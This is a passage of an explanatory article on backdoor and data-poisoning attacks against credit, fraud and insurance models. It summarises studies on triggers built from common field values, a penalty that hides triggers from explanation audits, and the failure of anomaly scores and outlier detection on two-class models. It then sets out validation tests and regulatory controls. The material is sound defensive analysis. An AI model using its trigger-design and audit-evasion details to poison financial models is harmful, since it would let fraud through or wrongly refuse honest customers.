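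Deepfakes attack identity checks without tampering with the model. A criminal who only wants to pass a face check may find a deepfake easier, because a composite backdoor requires control over the network's training. The backdoor is mainly a concern when the attacker is the supplier or someone working for the supplier.

### News classification for trading

Lin and colleagues' news classifier sorted reports by topic. A trading firm is more likely to use a model that classifies news as positive, negative or neutral for a company's share price, and the composite attack's design is poorly suited to such a model.

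With n classes, an attacker can choose two trigger labels and a target in n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 ways, so three classes allow only three combinations. The attacker could make positive and negative news together count as neutral, positive and neutral news count as negative, or negative and neutral news count as positive. All of these mixtures are common in financial reporting. For example, a company may report higher profits and a lower forecast in the same statement. The backdoor would activate so often that the firm using the model would probably notice the errors.

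An attacker could instead use two subjects that rarely appear together as the trigger and "positive" as the target label. This would resemble the two-key attacks on language models more than class mixing, because the subjects are not classes the model predicts. A wrong label is more likely to cause a bad trade at a firm that acts on a single headline than at one that combines many reports with price data.

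The survey also mentions attacks that replace letters in financial news with similar-looking characters. These are evasion attacks, which fool a model nobody has tampered with, so they are not evidence about backdoors.

### Why class mixing does not fit an approve-or-refuse model

A model that only approves or refuses applications has two classes, so the formula above gives zero. The attack mixes features from two classes, A and B, to make the model output a third class, C. If the attacker mixes an approved application with a refused one, those two classes are A and B, and the model has no other class to serve as C.

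Mixing also fails for individual records. An application has only one age and one income, so it can't contain two applicants the way a photograph can show two faces. If the mixer takes half of the fields from each of two applicants, the result describes a third applicant.

The result may also be impossible. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, test financial models on records that have to obey rules such as this one, which links the monthly instalment to the other terms of a loan:

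instalment = P × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

Here P is the loan amount, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332. Suppose a mixer copies a loan amount of 20,000 from another application and leaves the other fields alone. The instalment should now be about 664, but the record still has 332, so a simple check would reject the record. This mismatch is similar to the seam in a mixed image, but easier to find.

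In tabular data, the closest counterpart to a composite trigger is a combination of ordinary field values, such as a certain occupation and a certain loan purpose. Each value is common and harmless alone. A decision tree can directly represent a rule that requires both, by testing the occupation at one branch and the loan purpose at the next. Boosted trees, which add up the results of many small trees, remain common in finance.

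However, a field value, like a key word in a prompt, may affect the model's output only because of the poisoned training. A credit model may not have used the applicant's occupation before the poisoning, so the explanation for the failed scans of 2020 may not apply to tabular data.

### Fields an applicant can control

A trigger is useful only if the attacker can put it into a real loan application. A borrower can influence the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records.

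*FraudBench* shows how much such limits can matter, although it tests evasion, not backdoors. In its first test on loan data from Lending Club, the attack changed records freely, and invalid ones were discarded afterwards. Out of a test set of roughly 26,800 records, an average of only 3.7 valid records with a changed prediction remained. When the attack instead repaired each record as it ran and changed only fields a borrower could influence, the average rose to 2,832.3. The first figure was low because the attack was poorly designed, so it is little evidence that the model is safe.

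On a set of online card transactions, restricting the fields the attack could change had the opposite effect. Attack success was 93.7 when the records were repaired during the attack, and it fell to 4.3 when the attack could not change the fields that only the institution controls. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with the fields the model relies on.

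A backdoor attacker faces the same limits when using the trigger, but can also use poisoned training records to teach the model to rely on a field it would otherwise have ignored. A low score in an evasion test therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from backdoors.

### Three common values in loan records

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) published the closest counterpart to a composite trigger in a table, in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*. They attacked three transformer models designed for tables on four main datasets, one of which held about 589,000 loan records in two classes.

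The researchers first used a trigger in a single field, set to a value 10% beyond its normal range. The backdoor needed very few poisoned records, but a range check would find them. To make the trigger less conspicuous, the researchers chose the three fields that mattered most to ordinary models and set each to its most common value. They gave these records the target label and checked that no clean record contained all three values.

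The attack's success rate was close to 100% for nearly every combination of model and dataset when up to 3% of the training data was poisoned. The exception was one model that averaged 90% on an astronomy dataset. Clean accuracy hardly changed, although on the loan data it was only 66% to 67% to begin with. The attack also worked on XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. On DeepFM, another type of neural network, five runs on the loan data with 3% poisoning gave success rates of 81%, 92%, 95%, 98% and 99%.

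This attacker needs less access than the composite attacker of 2020. Pleiter and colleagues assume access to the training data but no knowledge of the model's design, so a dishonest data supplier could carry out the attack. Using ordinary-looking values requires poisoning more records. At a poisoning rate of 3%, a lender with 100,000 training records would have 3,000 poisoned ones.

A high attack success rate (ASR) can also occur without a backdoor. On one physics dataset, the three values chosen as the trigger already made a clean model predict the target class in most cases. Such values are a natural trigger in tabular data, so an ASR needs to be compared with a clean model's result on the same inputs.

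Checking for clean records with all three values reduces the risk of accidental activation, but it does not test whether two of the three would be enough to activate the backdoor. Ordinary training data may help the attacker, because many clean records contain one of the common values and keep their true labels, which discourages the model from responding to one value alone. Ordinary pictures of A or B have the same effect in the 2020 attack.

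The trigger does not work everywhere. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, tested it again on other data, with 2% of the records poisoned. All three also worked on the earlier study. These are the success rates:

| Dataset | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 15.2% | 17.5% | 2.0% | 18.6% |
| Bank marketing | 28.8% | 78.1% | 24.2% | 99.3% |
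| Card fraud | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.3% | 100.0% |

The figures may be low because common values can easily occur together. If many clean records contain the whole combination under their true labels, they contradict the poisoned records and the model cannot learn the rule. A useful trigger must therefore be a rare combination of ordinary values, and some tables have fewer of these than others.

Pleiter and colleagues also tried a defence called Spectral Signatures, which needs the training data and looks for records whose internal representations differ from the rest. It separated most poisoned records from clean ones, though less clearly for the three-value trigger on some datasets. The defence mostly failed when the attacker chose the trigger values that were most common in the target class instead of in the whole dataset.

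### Two insurance datasets, two different results

*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024) uses patterns of ordinary field values as triggers in two public insurance datasets. The team, which includes employees of the German insurer Debeka, trained a neural network and a boosted-tree model on each dataset.

The health insurance models predicted a customer's claim amount from 12 fields and were trained on 11,123 records. The attack patterns set three or five fields to fixed values, for example a particular disease, city and job, and the poisoned records had a low claim amount.

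Adding a single poisoned record halved the predicted claim for that record. This could be simple memorisation, so the team also tested 20 other records that shared the pattern but differed in most other fields. The median prediction for these also fell after the team added only a few poisoned records. The attack still worked when the team varied the remaining fields of each poisoned record, and the models' overall error stayed about the same.

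The number of possible combinations helps explain why so few poisoned records were enough. The data contain 10 disease categories, 91 cities and 35 jobs, which allow 31,850 combinations. There is only about one training record for every three combinations, so a poisoned record may be the only example of its combination, with no clean record to offset its effect. A large lender with millions of customers but only a few broad categories would be less vulnerable.

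The second dataset held 15,420 car insurance claims, of which 6% were fraudulent. The attack aimed to make the models classify a fraudulent claim as honest. The team usually had to add at least 200 copies of a record to a training set of 12,335 before that record's score fell below the decision threshold. One pattern affected the neural network after 40 records, mainly because it included a car make that appeared only three times in the training data, but it needed more than 200 to work reliably on other claims.

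Identical records are also easy to find. When the team varied the poisoned records, the tree model resisted all three patterns. The neural network responded to one, but unreliably, even after 1,000 poisoned records were added. Precision and recall did not change, so the usual performance checks would not have shown that the attacks had been tried or that they had failed.

Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The car dataset has more fields and fewer rare values that strongly affect the prediction. The car fraud neural network was also far smaller than the health network, with 701 adjustable values against 52,291. Making the car fraud models more complex made them easier to attack, especially the tree model, but simplifying the health network did not noticeably protect it.

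The team also mention that they emphasized catching as much fraud as possible. During training, they weighted a fraudulent claim 16 times as heavily as an honest one in the neural network and about 60 times as heavily in the tree model. The poisoned claims were labeled "honest", so each had little influence. A model set up to avoid false accusations might be easier to poison.

Neither experiment measured how the models responded to incomplete patterns, so the results show that a combination of values can change predictions, but not that the whole combination is necessary. If the disease and the city were enough to trigger the backdoor without the job, it would affect many more customers than intended.

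An attacker outside the company would face further obstacles. The insurer may remove duplicates or drop a field that the pattern needs. A customer who gives a false age or disease risks voiding the contract. For models that an insurer uses internally, Kühlem and colleagues consider the risk from outsiders relatively low and the risk from insiders higher. They also point out that a broker or a single local branch might be able to introduce records.

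### CatBack: a calculated shift

Tajalli and colleagues designed *CatBack* to use every kind of field, including categorical ones such as occupation. They first turn each category into a number based on how often it occurs, then calculate one shift that moves records towards the target class while keeping their values close to common ones. Every record gets the same shift, but the resulting values differ because the original values differ.

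This trigger is not composite, because it does not require any particular set of familiar values, but it shows what an attacker can do with a table when the trigger does not have to be simple. With 2% of the records poisoned, success rates on the bank marketing data ranged from 88.2% to 100% across the four models. A shift calculated on one model also worked on XGBoost, without the attacker needing to know XGBoost's design.

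The team also submitted poisoned data to Google's AutoML, a commercial service that trains models automatically. The attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on bank marketing and 100% on card fraud, and the service gave no warning. A standard training service can therefore accept poisoned data, though a bank's own checks might still detect the backdoor afterwards.

The card fraud results are hard to interpret because only about 0.2% of the transactions are fraudulent. A thief would want the model to classify a fraudulent payment as legitimate. With "legitimate" as the target, most of the reported success rates were about 99.9%. But the paper's definition of attack success rate (ASR) does not exclude transactions that are already legitimate. If the tests included them, a model that ignored the trigger would still score about 99.8%. The results with "fraud" as the target are more convincing, but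 that attack blocks legitimate payments instead of letting fraudulent ones through.

The team also designed the shift to move records towards the target class and optimised it to change a clean model's predictions. Part of the attack's success may therefore come from evasion, which would work without any poisoning.

### Why two-class models defeat the usual anomaly score

Tajalli and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and Beatrix detected none of the *CatBack* backdoors. On models with two classes, this result follows from arithmetic and gives almost no information about the backdoor.

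Suppose Neural Cleanse reconstructs triggers of sizes 12 and 60 for a two-class model. The median is 36, both sizes lie 24 away from it, and so the median absolute deviation is also 24. The anomaly index is

24 / (1.4826 × 24) = 0.6745

Any two different sizes, even 1 and 1,000, give the same index, so a two-class model can never reach the threshold of 2.

The published scores fit this calculation. Four of the five datasets have two classes, and 23 of their 24 scores lie between 0.66 and 0.69, for clean and backdoored models alike. The Beatrix test on collected inputs, which also uses a threshold of 2, standardises its scores in a similar way and then takes the logarithm. On two-class data, 11 of its 12 results are −0.394, the logarithm of 0.6745.

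Only the forest data, with seven classes, properly tested these two defences, and the backdoored models stayed below both thresholds on it. Pleiter and colleagues had already noted that Neural Cleanse fails with two classes. For a bank, this means that a normal anomaly score on an approve-or-refuse model is no evidence that the model is safe. A validator would need a different comparison, such as comparing the model's trigger sizes with those of other models for the same task that the bank knows are clean.

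The *CatBack* results for other defences are mixed. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are least active on clean data and then retrains the network briefly. The paper's abstract lists it among the defences that fail, but its effect depended on the model:

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy after pruning | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | SAINT | 86.9% | 99.96% |
| Bank marketing | FT-Transformer | 80.9% | 23.3% |
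| Card fraud | SAINT | 99.95% | 91.5% |
| Card fraud | FT-Transformer | 99.95% | 0.15% |

In the last row, pruning removed the backdoor without visibly harming the model. Spectral Signatures failed in more than three quarters of cases overall, but it mostly found the poisoned records in the bank marketing data.

Standard outlier detection, which looks for unusual records, did badly. On the census data, Isolation Forest flagged 520 clean records and none of the 520 poisoned ones. DBSCAN found 94 of the poisoned records but also flagged 14,204 of the 25,528 clean ones. A data team that relies on outlier detection would miss triggers whose values are all ordinary.

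### Audits based on explanations

Auditors of financial models often use explanation methods, which score each field's contribution to a decision. An unusually high score for an unimportant field might expose a backdoor. Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, show that someone who controls training can make this check misleading. They add a training penalty that discourages the model from showing a strong response to the trigger fields, and the explanation then attributes the decision to other fields.

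They tested this on a German credit dataset and on the online card transactions that *FraudBench* also uses:

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Score of the trigger fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Clean | 72.4% | – | – |
| German credit | Ordinary backdoor | 62.9% | 88.0% | 0.403 |
| German credit | Backdoor with penalty | 63.2% | 90.0% | 0.020 |
| Card transactions | Clean | 92.3% | – | – |
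| Card transactions | Ordinary backdoor | 92.5% | 100% | 1.248 |
| Card transactions | Backdoor with penalty | 92.5% | 100% | 0.002 |

The penalty removed almost all visible trace, but the German credit backdoor would still have been easy to notice because clean accuracy fell by more than nine points. Its trigger was a single ordinary category of sex and marital status. Honest applicants also belonged to that category, and the model would have misclassified many of them.

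On the card data, an accuracy of 92.5% does not show whether the model still catches fraud. *FraudBench* reports that 3.5% of those transactions are fraudulent, so a model that called every transaction legitimate would be right 96.5% of the time on the original data.

The attacks also assume full control of training and a poisoning rate of 15%. In both financial tests, the target was the unfavourable answer, credit risk or fraud, so the tests show more directly how an attacker could sabotage honest customers than how one could obtain a loan.

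The card trigger combined a device type with a change in the payment amount, so it is a little closer to a composite trigger. But Kumar and Kasyap did not test a combination in which each part had to be harmless alone.

Explanations are still useful for other purposes, but an auditor should not treat a low score as proof that a field has no effect. If a backdoor works, removing its trigger must change the model's output on at least some inputs. An auditor can test this directly by changing fields and comparing outputs, without relying on explanation scores, but it is hard to know which fields to change.

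### A validator's example

Suppose a bank buys a credit model with 200 yes-or-no fields. The supplier has trained it to approve anyone for whom two particular fields are both "yes". One of these values applies to 2% of applicants and the other to 3%. If the fields are independent, both apply to

0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006

or 0.06% of applicants. A validation set of 50,000 records would contain about 30 of them. Even if the model got all 30 wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.06 percentage points.

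Real fields are often related, so the number of records containing both values could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. An attacker who knows the data would look for two values that rarely occur together, which makes the backdoor even harder to find in ordinary records.

The bank does not know which pair of fields to examine, and 200 fields form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If the validator tests each pair for an unusual approval rate at the 1% significance level, the tests will produce about 199 false alarms in a clean model.

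A stricter threshold can miss a real backdoor. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 1%, the validator would have to flag only results that occur by chance less than once in about two million tests. Suppose the model normally approves 70% of applicants. The probability that it would approve all 30 people with the pair by chance is 0.7³⁰, or about one in 44,000, so the validator would miss the backdoor even though it works every time. If the model normally approved only half of applicants, the probability would be about one in a billion, and the validator would find the pair.

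Changing records is more effective than waiting for the right ones to appear. The validator can take 1,000 applications that the model refuses, set one field to "yes", then the other, then both. In an invented result:

| Change | Applications now approved |
|---|---|
| First field only | 30 |
| Second field only | 40 |
| Both fields | 950 |

The two separate effects explain at most 70 approvals, so 880 depend on the combination. This test needs only the model's outputs, so it works on boosted trees, for which gradient-based scanners are unsuitable. It is the tabular equivalent of mixing pairs of classes.

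Testing all pairs this way takes about 20 million predictions, or a little over three minutes at 100,000 predictions per second. Testing combinations of three fields would take about 3.6 hours, and four about 7.5 days. Even the longest run is practical for a bank that may use the model for years.

Numerical fields are harder to test. The loan data of Pleiter and colleagues have 60 numerical fields. If the validator divides each into ten ranges, there are about 34 million combinations of three ranges from different fields, and testing each combination on 1,000 records would take about four days. The test could still miss a backdoor that responds only to exact values within a range.

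The changed records also have to be valid, because we learn little from a model's answer to an impossible application. Discarding invalid records afterwards would repeat the mistake that *FraudBench* exposed, so the validator should build valid ones from the start. Some strong combinations will be legitimate, since a large loan may be safe with a high income and risky without one. Someone therefore still has to judge the candidates that the test produces.

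### Comparing models and tracing their origin

The bank can shorten that list by comparing the model with a second one trained independently for the same task. A combination that matters for a good economic reason should affect both models, so the bank has a reason to investigate any that changes the answer in only one. This comparison serves the same purpose as Ex-RAY does for images.

Comparing the two models works best on the records that the validator has deliberately changed, and is much less useful on ordinary records. If two clean models would disagree on 5% of 50,000 applicants, the 30 applicants with the trigger are hard to find among 2,500 other disagreements.

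The second model also needs different training data. *CatBack* worked on several kinds of model when they learned from the same poisoned records, so changing the architecture alone gives little protection. A small bank without a second source of data could at least train a simple model on its own past loans for comparison.

Kühlem and colleagues consider clean training data probably the most effective defence for an insurer. This means keeping a record of where each entry came from, who changed it and who assigned its label, so that the insurer can check whether one broker or branch supplied most of the records with an unusual combination. Removing duplicates stops the crudest attacks, and leaving out fields that barely improve the model gives an attacker fewer fields to use in a trigger.

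In credit data, the label usually records whether a borrower repaid, so an outsider cannot simply choose it, and changing it later requires access to the lender's database. Pleiter and colleagues found that an attack without false labels also worked on the loan data, using a single out-of-range value, but it needed twice the poisoning rate. Restricting who can edit recorded outcomes is therefore more useful than adding another outlier filter.

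None of this helps against a supplier who trains the model and adds the poisoned records privately. A bank could ask for the data and training code and repeat the training itself. Small differences between the two models would be normal, but a combination of features that affects only the supplier's model would be suspicious. If the supplier refuses, the bank can only test the finished model.

Regular retraining on data the bank controls may weaken a backdoor, but not reliably. After Tajalli and colleagues changed the distribution of the census data and retrained, the attack success rate was 19.4% in one model and 99.4% in another.

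### Rules on models, suppliers and poisoning

Financial supervisors already expect many of these controls, though mostly for reasons other than backdoors. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to have their models, including those bought from vendors, validated by people independent of the developers. The guidance predates research on neural network backdoors and addresses errors and misuse. A validator could follow it carefully and confirm that a model performs well on ordinary applicants without ever testing the combination of fields that triggers a backdoor.

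The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to assess their technology suppliers, keep a register of contracts with them, and secure rights of access and audit where a service supports a critical function. Those rights could give a bank the training records it needs. DORA applies more clearly to a model that a supplier runs as a continuing service than to a model file that a bank downloads once.

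Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers backdoor attacks by requiring high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and the manipulation of pretrained components. It does not prescribe a test, but a bank could not satisfy it merely by reporting a normal Neural Cleanse score.

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The credit entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and the biometric entry excludes face verification that only confirms a person's claimed identity. A car insurer's fraud model and a bank's selfie check may therefore fall outside the high-risk duties, although both are plausible targets for attack. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring to 2 December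 2027.
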